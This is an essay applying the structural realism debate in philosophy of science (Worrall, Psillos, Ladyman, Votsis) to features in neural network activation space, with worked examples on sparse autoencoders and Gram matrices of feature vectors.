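# Structure and Intrinsic Nature in Neural Network Features

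## Structural realism and features in activation space

Structural realism is a position in the philosophy of science about how much of a successful theory we should believe. Structural realists hold that our best theories correctly describe the structure of the unobservable world, meaning the relations among things nobody can see, such as electrons and fields. They either suspend judgement about what those things are in themselves or deny that there is anything to know beyond the structure. Philosophers developed the position for physics, but a similar contrast between structure and nature arises in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers there describe what a network represents by listing its *features*. They usually specify a feature by a direction in a high-dimensional space, a length, and relations to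 other things in the network, so the description appears to be purely structural.

### Two arguments and a compromise

Scientific realists believe that the unobservable things in our most successful theories exist and are roughly as the theories describe them. Their main argument is that the theories' success would be an enormous coincidence if nothing like those things existed. Physicists use theories about electrons, for example, to correctly predict the results of experiments that nobody had run when the theories were devised. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle", and philosophers have called this the no-miracles argument ever since. Many philosophers regard it as the best argument for realism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007). P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender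 object that we can't infer that a successful theory is probably true without knowing what share of all candidate theories is true, which nobody knows.

The opposing argument comes from history. In 1981, Larry Laudan pointed out that scientists have rejected many theories that once worked well, and that we now think the central terms of those theories refer to nothing. There is no caloric, the fluid that was supposed to be heat, and no ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Laudan argued that our current theories are no different in kind, so we should expect them to be rejected too.

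Realists usually reply that only mature theories that made novel predictions count, which excludes most of Laudan's examples but not the ether theory of light. Siméon Poisson derived from Augustin Fresnel's version of that theory that a bright spot should appear in the middle of the shadow of a round disc. Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago looked and found the spot. Even one such case is a problem for realism, without any induction over the history of science. If Fresnel's theory succeeded although its central term referred to nothing, then something other than truth explains its success, and the same explanation might apply to our own theories.

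John Worrall's paper of 1989 offered a compromise, and Fresnel was his example. Fresnel took light to be a vibration in an elastic solid that fills all space. James Clerk Maxwell later described it as a disturbance in an electromagnetic field, which is not a solid and is not made of anything that moves to and fro. About what light is, the two theories disagree completely. But consider Fresnel's equations for what happens when light strikes glass. For light vibrating at right angles to the plane in which the ray travels and bends, the reflected amplitude is a fraction of the incoming one, and the size of that fraction is

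sin(*i* − *r*) / sin(*i* + *r*),

where *i* is the angle at which the light arrives and *r* the angle at which it continues inside the glass. If the light arrives at 45 degrees and the glass has a refractive index of 1.5, then *r* is about 28 degrees, the fraction is about 0.30, and the glass reflects about 9 per cent of the light's intensity. Maxwell's theory yields the same equation and the same 9 per cent. For Fresnel, the amplitude measured how far the ether moved. In Maxwell's theory it measures the strength of an electric field. Worrall concluded that the continuity between the theories "is one of form or structure, not of content".

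He therefore recommended believing in the structure that a theory's equations express, while withholding belief from its account of what has that structure. The theory's success is then no miracle, because it got something right about the world beyond the observations. The history of discarded theories is also less alarming, since we never had good reason to believe the part that scientists threw away.

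The Fresnel case supports Worrall's view better than most, because Fresnel's equations passed into the new theory intact. More often, old equations survive only as a limit of new ones, as classical mechanics does when Planck's constant is small relative to the quantities involved in quantum mechanics. Structure can also survive when the old theory had no equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning bodies release. Phlogiston chemists classified burning, breathing and the calcination of metals as one kind of process, and smelting ore as its reverse. Antoine Lavoisier kept this classification when he replaced phlogiston with oxygen.

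Stathis Psillos, a standard scientific realist, argues instead that Fresnel's word "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field, so the central term of Fresnel's theory did refer to something. Worrall thinks this misses the difficulty. Two theories can refer to the same thing and still give irreconcilable accounts of what it is like, and Fresnel's account of what light is like turned out to be wrong.

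### What is left when the natures go

"Structure" has a precise meaning in much of this literature. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, define a structure as a set of objects together with a list of relations on that set. For example, three people of different heights form a *concrete structure* under the relation "taller than". The first is taller than the second and third, and the second is taller than the third. Three books of different prices show the same pattern under the relation "more expensive than". This shared pattern is an *abstract structure*. Equations also specify abstract structures. Hooke's law, *F* = −*ks*, relates the force of a spring to how far it is stretched. Without that physical interpretation, the equation specifies the set of all pairs of numbers (*x*, *y*) with *y* = −*kx*.

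Worrall's paper left unclear whether natures are hidden or absent, and in 1998 James Ladyman separated the two readings. *Epistemic structural realism* is the view that things in the unobservable world have natures, but we can know only its structure. Bertrand Russell had already written in 1912 that physical objects "remain unknown in their intrinsic nature". Some supporters hold that we can know the relations themselves, while Russell held that we can know only their logical properties, such as being transitive. *Ontic structural realism* is the view that structure is all there is, or that it is more basic than objects. French and Ladyman (2003), in *Remodelling structural realism*, propose to reconceive objects in structural terms, and Votsis (2012), in *How not to be a Realist*, calls Ladyman's original version the "no objects view". Michael Esfeld defends a milder version, on which objects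 exist but have no intrinsic properties over and above the relations in which they stand. Critics of the radical version usually object that relations need something to relate. Psillos argues that nobody can separate structure from nature in the way the epistemic version requires, and the mathematician Max Newman argued in 1928 that purely structural knowledge is close to trivial.

### Activation space and the residual stream

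A neural network processes its input in layers. For a given input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its *activation*, with one number for each neuron in the layer. An activation with *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, the layer's *activation space*, which contains every state the layer could be in. We can also think of the point as an arrow from the origin, with a *direction* and a length called its *norm*. To compare two arrows, we take their *inner product* by multiplying their corresponding coordinates and adding the results. For arrows of length 1, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

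Most current language models are transformers, a kind of network that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In a transformer a running vector accompanies each token through the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this *residual stream* as the central object of analysis. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. Both read from the stream and add their output to it. If *h*₀ is the vector for the input token, then, leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after layer ℓ is

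*h*ℓ = *h*₀ + (everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far).

Each layer adds to the output of earlier layers instead of overwriting it, so what an early layer wrote stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Early researchers looked for meaning in single neurons, and found that some respond to one recognisable thing but a great many respond to several unrelated ones. The residual stream gives a further reason to doubt that individual coordinates are meaningful. No operation in the architecture singles them out, so in theory one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and leave the computation unchanged. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that some coordinates are nevertheless special in trained models. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting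 a network's weights during training. But the effect is a by-product of training and gives no reason to expect one concept per coordinate.

So researchers turned to directions at an angle to the axes. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept by a direction, and an activation is approximately a sum of such directions, each multiplied by a strength that depends on the input. The superposition hypothesis adds that there are many more of these directions than dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular and must overlap a little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats both hypotheses as unproven. It describes the first as a useful approximation with known exceptions, such as concepts that several interacting subspaces represent jointly.

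### From one activation to a dictionary

A layer with two neurons is enough to see how this works. Let one feature vector be *f*₁ = (1, 0) and another *f*₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both have norm 1, and their inner product is 0.6, so they overlap a good deal. Suppose that on some input the first feature has strength 2 and the second has strength 5. The activation is

*h* = 2(1, 0) + 5(0.6, 0.8) = (2, 0) + (3, 4) = (5, 4).

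The network holds only the pair (5, 4), not the strengths 2 and 5, and one can't recover the strengths by taking inner products. The inner product of *h* with *f*₁ is 5 rather than 2, because the second feature contributes 5 × 0.6 = 3 along the direction of the first.

If we add a third vector, *f*₃ = (0, 1), to the list, the same activation is also 5*f*₁ + 4*f*₃. With more vectors than dimensions, there are always alternatives like this, and choosing between them requires a further principle. Researchers most often use sparsity, which means explaining each activation with few features and small strengths. Here both sums use two features, but the strengths add up to 7 in the first and 9 in the second, so we would choose the first.

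A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns the list of vectors and the strengths together. Researchers run a language model over a large body of text, collect the activations at one place in the model, and train the SAE to rewrite each of them. One half, the encoder, turns an activation *h* into a long list of strengths *z*, most of them zero. The other half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's *decoder vector* and adds up the results. The full list of decoder vectors is the *dictionary*. It is usually several times larger than the number of dimensions, so that for a layer with 4,096 dimensions and an expansion factor of 8 it holds 32,768 vectors. In the standard version, training minimises

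‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁,

where *D* is the dictionary written as a matrix. The first term measures the error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths, and the number λ sets how heavily they count. Some newer versions drop the penalty and simply keep the *k* largest strengths, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150.

Barez and colleagues explain that, during training, an SAE could reduce the penalty to almost nothing without changing its reconstruction, by making every strength tiny and every decoder vector correspondingly long. To prevent this, researchers typically fix the length of every decoder vector at 1. The norm of a dictionary feature is then a convention chosen by the people who trained the SAE, and *z* contains all the information about how strongly the feature is present.

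The entries in a trained dictionary are unlabelled. Entry 20,417, for example, is a list of 4,096 numbers. To find out what an entry stands for, researchers, or a language model they use, collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. The reconstruction is only approximate, and in a badly tuned SAE, 10 to 50 per cent of the entries almost never become active.

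### What researchers call a feature

The word "feature" has no settled use. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that it sometimes names a part of the network and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Even among parts of the network there are several candidates. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count four:

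- a single neuron;
- a direction in activation space along which some property of interest varies;
- an element of a dictionary that an SAE has learned, which they call the dominant current usage;
- a component of a circuit, that is, a node in a subnetwork that produces some behaviour.

As the short history of the field in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) shows, these approaches reflect different views about what needs explaining. They can be combined, and some recent circuits use dictionary elements as nodes. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses "feature" only for the units of an SAE. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any geometric structure in activation space, including curved surfaces, that predicts a concept and has the right effects on behaviour.

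From here on, "feature" means a direction in activation space with a strength on each input. This definition excludes the curved cases but covers the second and third uses, whether a researcher found the direction by comparing labelled examples or an SAE learned it.

Joshi and colleagues draw the comparison with structural realism themselves. They discuss proofs about which hidden variables a method can recover from data. They observe that such proofs never identify a unique set of variables, only a class of equivalent sets that share certain relations, and they think this fits structural realism better than the belief in one true set of underlying factors. Few other researchers seem to describe it this way. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, sorted five machine-learning papers by their philosophical commitments and found that none was structural realist, though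 five papers classified by one reader are weak evidence about the field.

One large difference from physics is that an engineer can print every weight and activation of a network at full stored precision, whereas nobody can look at an electron. If a feature has a nature we don't know, the reason is not that it is too small to see. It is also hard to say what that nature would be, whereas everyone understood Fresnel and Maxwell's disagreement about what vibrates. In the example above, we know that *f*₂ points along (0.6, 0.8), has norm 1, has an inner product of 0.6 with *f*₁, and has strength 5 on this input. In a real network, we could add which words activate it and how it affects the output. An epistemic structural realist would have to hold that this list still leaves out something about *f*₂, and an ontic structural realist that it leaves out nothing. If a description of a feature contains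 only direction, norm and relations, it is unclear whether the feature has any nature to contrast with its structure.

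## Psillos's argument that structure and nature cannot be separated

Epistemic structural realism needs a boundary between the structure of an unobservable thing, which science can discover, and its nature, which stays hidden. In a chapter of *Scientific Realism* (1999) revised from his 1995 paper, Psillos argues that there is no such boundary. If he is right, someone who accepts what physicists have found about the structure of light already knows something about what light is, and has no principled reason to stop at structure.

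### Properties, relations and nothing else

The argument has four steps:

1. To say what an entity is, one gives its properties and its relations to other things, including the laws it obeys.
2. A complete list of these properties and relations leaves nothing out.
3. So the nature of an entity is not something separate from its structure. The two form a continuum.
4. So we can know the nature of an entity as well as we can know its structure.

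Step 1 describes what scientists do. When they explain what an electron is, they give its mass, charge and spin and the equations that govern its behaviour, with no separate account of its nature. Step 2 is the claim that the electron has no further nature to describe. Votsis, in *The Epistemological Status of Scientific Theories*, quotes the passage in which Psillos calls talk of a further nature obscure. Psillos compares such talk to the medieval doctrine of forms and substances, which he thinks the seventeenth-century scientific revolution overthrew.

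Psillos's example is mass. Physicists learn more about the nature of mass by discovering more about its properties. Newton's second law relates a body's mass to the force on it and its acceleration. Mass also determines how strongly bodies attract each other, and Einstein found that a body at rest has an energy equal to its mass times the square of the speed of light. These findings all relate mass to something else, and together they are the best account anyone has of what mass is. If someone accepts all of them and still asks what mass is in itself, it is hard to see what would count as an answer.

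Chakravartty (2004), in *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism*, quotes David Papineau's remark that restricting belief to structural claims is "no restriction at all". This follows if knowledge of structure already includes knowledge of natures. Worrall wanted to withhold belief from the part of a theory that scientists tend to discard. If structure includes that part too, the history of discarded theories is as much a problem for him as for any other realist.

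Psillos also retells the history of light without distinguishing structure from nature. On his account, Fresnel was right that light needs a carrier, that its oscillations run at right angles to its path, and that it conserves energy. He was wrong that the carrier consists of molecules, that the oscillations have a mechanical basis, and that the amplitude of the wave reduces to the velocity of moving ether. Psillos sees no reason to classify the correct claims as "structure" and the mistakes as "nature". The sideways oscillation is, he writes, "as structural—and as natural" as the fact that light has a finite speed. This is persuasive, because oscillating sideways is surely part of what light is like. The equation Worrall relies on, for reflection at a glass surface, also makes no sense without sideways oscillation, because it applies only to light that vibrates in one particular sideways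 direction.

### Abstract and concrete structure

Redhead (2001), in *Quests of a Realist*, complains that Psillos never clearly explains what he means by structure. This matters because Psillos's argument is much stronger for concrete structure than for abstract structure. Redhead uses isomorphism to get from concrete structures to the abstract pattern they share. Two concrete structures are *isomorphic* if we can pair their elements one to one so that a relation holds among elements of one structure exactly when the corresponding relation holds among their partners in the other.

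Votsis mentions that diamond is harder than topaz and topaz is harder than apatite. A jeweller who knows this concrete structure can tell which stone will scratch which. The abstract structure is only that some relation puts three things in order, which is equally true of three people of different heights. Physically different systems can also share an equation. Frigg and Votsis give the example of a lead ball bouncing on a metal spring and the voltage across a condenser, which obey the same one.

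If "structure" means concrete structure, Psillos's argument is strong. Someone who knows that diamond is harder than topaz knows something about what diamond is like. If they also know its density, its melting point, the arrangement of its atoms and so on, it is difficult to name anything they are missing. The argument fails if "structure" means abstract structure, because a complete list of the formal properties of "harder than" doesn't include hardness. Step 2 may be true of the full list of properties and relations, but abstract structure includes only the formal properties of those relations.

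Votsis bases his reply on this difference. By "structure" he means only the logical and mathematical properties of a thing, the ones that isomorphism preserves, and these are a proper subset of all its properties. If a thing's nature is the full set, as Psillos holds, then whoever knows its structure knows part of its nature, but it doesn't follow that anyone can know the rest. Votsis also objects to the word "continuum", because a continuum has two opposite ends with something in between, and a set and its subset are not opposites. This objection is a little literal-minded, since Psillos probably means only that nobody can say where structure stops and nature begins. But Votsis can say where structure stops, because he limits it to the properties that isomorphism preserves.

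Frigg and Votsis distinguish structure from nature with a different pair of terms. A predicate's *extension* is the set of things it applies to, and its *intension* is its meaning. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to the same animals but mean different things. Someone given only a list of those animals couldn't tell which predicate had produced it, but could rule out "creature with a pharynx", because planarian flatworms have a pharynx but neither a heart nor a kidney. So an extension gives some information about the meaning without determining it. Frigg and Votsis answer step 4 by arguing that if scientific revolutions mostly preserve extensions and overthrow intensions, natures are harder to know than structures. That condition is doubtful, because equations seldom carry over to a new theory as neatly as Fresnel's did.

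Votsis also comes close to accusing Psillos of contradicting himself. Elsewhere in the chapter, Psillos argues that some non-structural content survives when one theory replaces another, but identifying such content requires distinguishing structure from everything else. Psillos could reply that he is using his opponents' terms only to refute them. Votsis thinks the examples fail anyway, because the content that supposedly survives is structural. The conservation of energy, for instance, is an equation between measurable quantities.

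### Whether knowledge can stop at the pattern

The distinction between abstract structure and everything else is therefore sharp enough, but it is less clear that anyone could know only the abstract structure of something unobservable.

Redhead accepts that the structure of the relations a thing enters into is part of what we mean by its nature, but calls this "a semantic red herring". He thinks the structural realist can still say that we can know only the structural part of a thing's nature. Physicists may need to posit a particular relation to explain their results, but on Redhead's view the evidence entitles them to believe only that this relation has a certain form.

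Psillos answered with another example about mass in the same symposium. Protons have more mass than electrons. The relation "has more mass than" has a certain form: nothing has more mass than itself, no two things each have more mass than the other, and if *a* has more mass than *b* and *b* has more than *c*, then *a* has more than *c*. Psillos thinks a physicist can believe that protons and electrons stand in a relation of this form only because she believes that protons have more mass. Her warrant for the abstract structure comes from the concrete one. She can afterwards retreat to the weaker and therefore safer claim that protons and electrons stand in some relation with this form, but then structural realism becomes, in Psillos's words, "a mere word of caution" rather than a principle about the limits of knowledge. Frigg and Votsis largely agree. They write that if we can pick out the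 particular relation, we are ordinary realists, and if we can't, it is difficult to see where the warrant for its form comes from.

However, Psillos's own account of Maxwell seems to contain a counterexample. Maxwell pointed out that one can describe a wave of light as an oscillation of the form

*A* cos(*nt* − *px* + *a*),

where *A* is the amplitude, *t* is time and *x* is distance along the light's path, without deciding what it is that oscillates. It could be a displacement, a rotation or an electrical disturbance, or anything else that can take both positive and negative values. Psillos himself stresses that one can have abundant evidence for such "geometrical features" while still not knowing which physical quantity has them. In a case like that, the warrant for the form doesn't depend on a warrant for the particular quantity.

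I don't think this helps the structural realist as much as it first appears to, because Maxwell's description was never purely abstract. The symbols *t* and *x* stood for time and distance, and he knew that the oscillation was at right angles to the path. Only the oscillating quantity was unspecified. He therefore had a concrete structure with one gap, which is much more than isomorphism preserves. Psillos adds that Maxwell later filled the gap by concluding that light is an electromagnetic disturbance, and he sees no reason why evidence could not fill other gaps of this kind. A structural realist might answer that this one has reopened, because quantum electrodynamics has replaced Maxwell's theory of the field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Holger Lyre has extended Worrall's example of continuity to that transition.

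### Dispositions

Chakravartty agrees with Psillos that to know structures is to know natures, but he still thinks the two are different. He uses "structure" in the concrete sense, to mean relations among the properties of things. These properties are causal, meaning that they dispose things to behave in certain ways. Mass disposes a body to accelerate when a force acts on it, and the volume of a gas disposes the gas to build up pressure when heated. When we discover how things relate, we therefore also learn about the properties that make them relate that way, and these properties belong to the things' natures. On this view, the central claim of epistemic structural realism, that we can know structures without knowing natures, is false.

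But a thing keeps its properties even when it isn't in the corresponding relations. A body has mass even when no force acts on it. Chakravartty identifies structures with relations, so when a relation doesn't obtain, the nature is present without the structure. He describes the structures as "encoded" in the natures.

This is a real difference, but an epistemic structural realist can't use it. She needs a nature that stays hidden when we know the structure, and we learn about Chakravartty's natures together with the structures. The difference also depends on counting only the relations that hold at the moment. Physicists usually describe a body by how it would accelerate under any force, and that description applies even when no force is acting on it.

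Chakravartty disagrees with Papineau's remark. He thinks that standard realists have moved towards structuralism to answer their critics, usually without admitting it, rather than structuralism having collapsed into standard realism. As evidence, he cites Psillos's statement that scientists who describe an entity "talk about the way in which this entity is structured". Frigg and Votsis reasonably wonder whether his view is still a kind of epistemic structural realism, since it leaves nothing that we know only structurally. Chakravartty and Psillos seem to disagree less about what we can know than about what to call it, although they later argued over whether properties defined by their dispositions depend on one another for their identity.

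### Where a collapse leads

How much damage Psillos does also depends on what the structural realist says we can't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three versions of the epistemic view:

- *We can know the properties and relations of things, but not the individuals that have them.* Psillos's argument is at its strongest here. Once we have all the properties and relations, the unknown remainder is a bare individual with nothing further to know about it.
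- *We can know how things relate to one another, but not their intrinsic properties*, the ones they have independently of other things. The argument works here only if the intrinsic properties turn out to be relational after all, or if there are none. Frank Jackson, who thinks that we know almost nothing about the intrinsic nature of the world, concedes that one could escape his conclusion by identifying the natures of things with their relational properties. He objects that it would then be a mystery what stands in the relations.
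- *We can know only the formal features of the relations.* This is Russell's view, and the argument is at its weakest against it, for the reasons that Votsis gives.

Even if the argument succeeds against one of these versions, so that there is no hidden nature behind the structure, it leaves open what we should believe instead. Psillos concludes that we can know natures and should be ordinary scientific realists. As Votsis recounts, in 1998 James Ladyman instead took Psillos's objection, along with Newman's, to show that the epistemic version can't cope with radical changes of theory, and he proposed ontic structural realism in its place. Morganti (2004), in *On the Preferability of Epistemic Structural Realism*, quotes Ladyman's proposal to take structure as "primitive and ontologically subsistent".

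Psillos and Ladyman disagree over the phrase "properties and relations" in step 1, where Psillos includes both. If some of the properties are intrinsic, such as the mass or charge of an electron, then a complete description of the world contains more than relations, and Psillos is right to call the result realism about things and their natures. Ladyman needs the properties to reduce to relations or be eliminated. The collapse argument doesn't establish this, and he relies on a separate argument from quantum mechanics, which seems to leave open whether particles are individuals at all. Votsis thinks Ladyman gave up on the epistemic version too hastily. Morganti would rather suspend judgement about whether anything exists beyond the structures we can know, and he puts the burden of proof on those who say that nothing does.

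Ordinary realism brings back the problem that Worrall was trying to solve. If we can't divide Fresnel's theory into structure and nature, we need some other way to tell which parts of our present theories will last. Psillos proposes to believe the parts that contribute essentially to successful predictions and to distrust the idle ones. He points out that Fresnel derived his laws without any specific mechanical model of the ether. Fresnel needed the geometry of the rays, the conservation of energy, and the assumption that the amplitude of the wave is proportional to the velocity of the displaced ether, an assumption he used only to set up the energy equation. The details of the ether were idle, so a careful realist could have doubted them at the time. In the 2001 symposium, Otávio Bueno objects that showing a hypothesis to be essential would require ruling out every other hypothesis that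 yields the same prediction, including those that nobody has thought of yet. Psillos replies that he means only the available rivals, and that a hypothesis that later turns out to be replaceable may still be approximately true. This makes his dividing line provisional, whereas Votsis's doesn't change when somebody invents a new theory.

According to Votsis, Worrall suggested in talks and in private communication that all theoretical content is structural. Poincaré had written that people who see one theory after another abandoned see "ruins piled upon ruins", and Worrall suggested that there are no ruins. If so, Papineau is right that restricting belief to structure leaves out none of a theory's content. Worrall would not regard this as an objection, but Votsis does. He asks what structural realism was supposed to rescue us from if scientific revolutions destroy nothing. Scientists do make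 claims about the natures of things, and later scientists do reject them. Worrall could perhaps say that Fresnel's elastic solid was a picture attached to his theory and never part of its content. That would save the claim that all content is structural, but the old distinction between structure and nature would return as a distinction between the theory and the picture. In *Miracles and Models* (2007), Worrall still holds that the strongest reasonable claim about our successful theories is that they are approximately correct in structure. Psillos (2009), in *Is Structural Realism Possible?*, continues to doubt that structural realism is a viable form of realism.

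### The argument restated for features

Psillos wrote about light and mass, not about neural networks. One can nevertheless adapt his argument to the features that researchers find in a network's activation space. The adaptation needs a name for everything relational about a feature. Its *geometric profile* consists of its norm and its inner products with the other features of the same layer. Its *causal profile* is what produces it inside the network and what it changes downstream. Its *anchored profile* is its relations to identified inputs and outputs, such as the particular words that activate it. Together they make up its *full relational profile*. The argument then runs as follows:

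1. To say what a feature is, one gives its direction, its norm and its relations to other things.
2. Direction and norm are themselves relational.
3. No two features have the same full relational profile.
4. Once we have the full relational profile, nothing about the feature is left over.
5. So to know the full relational profile of a feature is to know the feature.

A vector's direction is relative to something else, although it seems to belong to the vector on its own, which is why premise 2 may look surprising. In the earlier example, the feature vectors were *f*₁ = (1, 0) and *f*₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The numbers 0.6 and 0.8 are the inner products of *f*₂ with the two axes, so they describe how *f*₂ lies in relation to those axes. If we turn the whole space by 90 degrees, all four coordinates change and the vectors become *f*₁ = (0, 1) and *f*₂ = (−0.8, 0.6), but their inner product is still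 0.6 and both norms are still 1. A norm is also relative, because it is a length compared with some unit, and the norm of a dictionary feature is usually a convention.

Premise 2 makes the adapted argument more radical than the original. Psillos lists properties as well as relations, and can allow that some of the properties are intrinsic. Under premise 2, the apparent properties of a feature are relations. If the argument is sound, it therefore leads towards Ladyman's conclusion rather than Psillos's. An ordinary realist about features could reject premise 2 and accept the rest.

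Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse, but the argument needs both. A fingerprint belongs to only one person, so a detective can use it to pick her out of millions, yet he may still know almost nothing about her. Similarly, a profile could single out one feature yet omit something about it. Premise 4 excludes this possibility. Conversely, if two features had the same profile, someone who knew the profile wouldn't know which of the two she was dealing with.

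The difference between abstract and concrete structure matters here as much as it does in physics. If we add a third vector, *f*₃ = (0, 1), the inner products are 0.6 for *f*₁ and *f*₂, 0.8 for *f*₂ and *f*₃, and 0 for *f*₁ and *f*₃. A university might set exams in mathematics and French, rescale both sets of marks to have a standard deviation of 1, and find no correlation between them. If it ranks applicants by 0.6 times the mathematics mark plus 0.8 times the French mark, this total has a correlation of 0.6 with mathematics and 0.8 with French. These correlations equal the inner products, so the marks and the vectors share an abstract structure, but someone could know the correlations without knowing anything about a neural network.

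The argument might work only if the profile goes beyond the abstract pattern and specifies vectors in a particular layer of a particular network, the words that activate them, and the later components that read them. But a structuralist may not be entitled to all this detail. Psillos argued in 2006 that we can't determine from structure alone which relations are the important ones.

Chakravartty's point about dispositions also applies to features. A feature with strength zero on some input still has its decoder vector, just as a body has mass when no force acts on it, but it changes nothing downstream on that input. Its causal profile must therefore include what it would change if it were active. Otherwise the feature would lose part of its profile whenever it was inactive, and premise 4 would be false for an uninteresting reason.

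Redhead's defence is harder to apply to network features. He could say that we have evidence only about the structural part of an electron's nature. But an engineer can read out every weight and activation of a network. Anyone who rejects the conclusion about features will have to find two features with the same profile, or name something about a feature that its profile leaves out.

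## What a feature's relational profile contains and whether it is unique

Premise 3 of the argument about features is that no two have the same full relational profile. We can test this premise more directly than the others, using linear algebra and experiments. Whether it is true depends on which relations we count.

### One feature, three profiles

Suppose that *f*₂ = (0.6, 0.8), from the earlier two-neuron layer, is active on words for rain. Its geometric profile consists of a norm of 1 and inner products of 0.6 with *f*₁ = (1, 0) and 0.8 with *f*₃ = (0, 1). Two vectors can be compared in other ways, but the inner product is enough here.

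To find the causal profile, we trace what produces the feature and what the feature affects. Suppose a neuron in an earlier layer adds (0.3, 0.4) to the residual stream whenever it fires. That is half of *f*₂, so this neuron helps produce the feature. A neuron in a later layer multiplies the two coordinates of the stream by 2 and 1 and adds the results. Each unit of *f*₂ then raises that neuron's input by 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so at strength 5 the feature raises it by 10. An engineer could work this out without knowing that the network processes text.

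The anchored profile adds the feature's relations to words. *f*₂ is active on "rain" and "drizzle" and inactive on "piano". It also affects which word the model outputs. At the end of a transformer, every word in the vocabulary has its own vector, and the word's score is the inner product of that vector with the final state of the stream (again leaving aside some rescaling). If the vector for "umbrella" is (0.5, 1), each unit of *f*₂ directly adds 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.1 to the score of "umbrella".

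### What the table of inner products fixes

We can collect the geometric profiles of a whole layer in one table, which mathematicians call the *Gram matrix*. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the inner product of *f*ᵢ and *f*ⱼ, so the diagonal contains the squared norms. For the three example vectors it is:

| | *f*₁ | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| *f*₂ | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
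| *f*₃ | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The table stays the same when we rotate the space by 90 degrees, as we did earlier with *f*₁ and *f*₂. The third vector becomes (−1, 0), and its inner product with the rotated *f*₂, (−0.8, 0.6), is still (−0.8)(−1) + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8. Reflecting the original vectors in the horizontal axis gives (1, 0), (0.6, −0.8) and (0, −1), which also have the same table.

Rotations and reflections are the only changes that have this effect. If two lists of vectors *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ and *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ in the same space have the same Gram matrix, then a single rotation or reflection, or a combination of the two, takes every *f*ᵢ to the corresponding *g*ᵢ. The proof is short. The squared length of any weighted sum *a*₁*f*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*f*ₙ is

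Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ (*f*ᵢ · *f*ⱼ),

which we can calculate from the table. The same weights applied to the *g* vectors therefore give a sum of the same length. Let *Q* be the rule that takes each weighted sum of *f* vectors to the sum of *g* vectors with the same weights. Some vectors may be weighted sums of the *f* vectors in two different ways. But then the difference between those two sums has length 0, so the difference between the corresponding sums of *g* vectors also has length 0, and *Q* gives only one answer. *Q* is linear and preserves lengths, which makes it a rotation, a reflection or a combination. If the *f* vectors don't fill the whole space, we can extend *Q* by pairing the directions perpendicular to them with the directions perpendicular to the *g* vectors.

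Someone with only the table could therefore rebuild the arrangement. She could put *f*₁ anywhere on the unit circle, say at (1, 0). Since *f*₂ has norm 1 and an inner product of 0.6 with *f*₁, it must be (0.6, 0.8) or (0.6, −0.8). If she chooses (0.6, 0.8), then *f*₃ can only be (0, 1). Her only arbitrary choices are the direction of *f*₁ and the side of it on which *f*₂ lies.

A realistic dictionary of 32,768 vectors in 4,096 dimensions has about 134 million coordinates. Specifying a rotation of that space takes about 8.4 million numbers, so the Gram matrix determines all but about a sixteenth of what the coordinates contain. The rest reflects only how the residual stream happens to be rotated, which makes no difference to the computation, although someone might still suggest that a feature's hidden nature lies there.

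### Features that share a geometric profile

The Gram matrix describes the arrangement of all the features together, but Premise 3 is about single features, and for these the labels on the table can mislead. The row for *f*₂ contains the entry "0.6 with *f*₁", which is informative only to someone who already knows which feature *f*₁ is. A fairer test is to remove the labels, shuffle the features, and see whether anyone could put the labels back. This is easy in the example because only one vector, *f*₂, overlaps with both of the others. Of the remaining two, *f*₁ is the one whose inner product with *f*₂ is 0.6.

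Now take three unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

*g*₁ = (1, 0), *g*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *g*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Consider three vectors of norm 1, each at 120 degrees to the other two. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so each pair has an inner product of −0.5. The table of inner products is therefore the same for all six possible orders of the vectors. Since each vector has the same norm and the same inner products with the other two, their geometry gives no way to tell them apart.

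This also happens outside specially chosen triangles. If a layer had few enough features for all their directions to be perpendicular, every pair would have an inner product of 0, and all features of norm 1 would have the same geometric profile. Features can differ in their geometric profiles only if they overlap or have different norms, and in most dictionaries all the norms are 1. Superposition therefore gives features their distinctive positions, although it also makes them harder to find.

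Philosophers of mathematics know this difficulty as the identity problem. Mathematical structuralists hold that what matters about numbers, points and sets is how they relate to each other. On a strong version of the view, mathematical objects "simply have no intrinsic nature" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Mathematical Structuralism*). The number 2 is then only a position in the structure of the natural numbers. John Burgess (1999) and Jukka Keränen (2001) objected that if a position consists only of its relations, two positions with the same relations should be one position.

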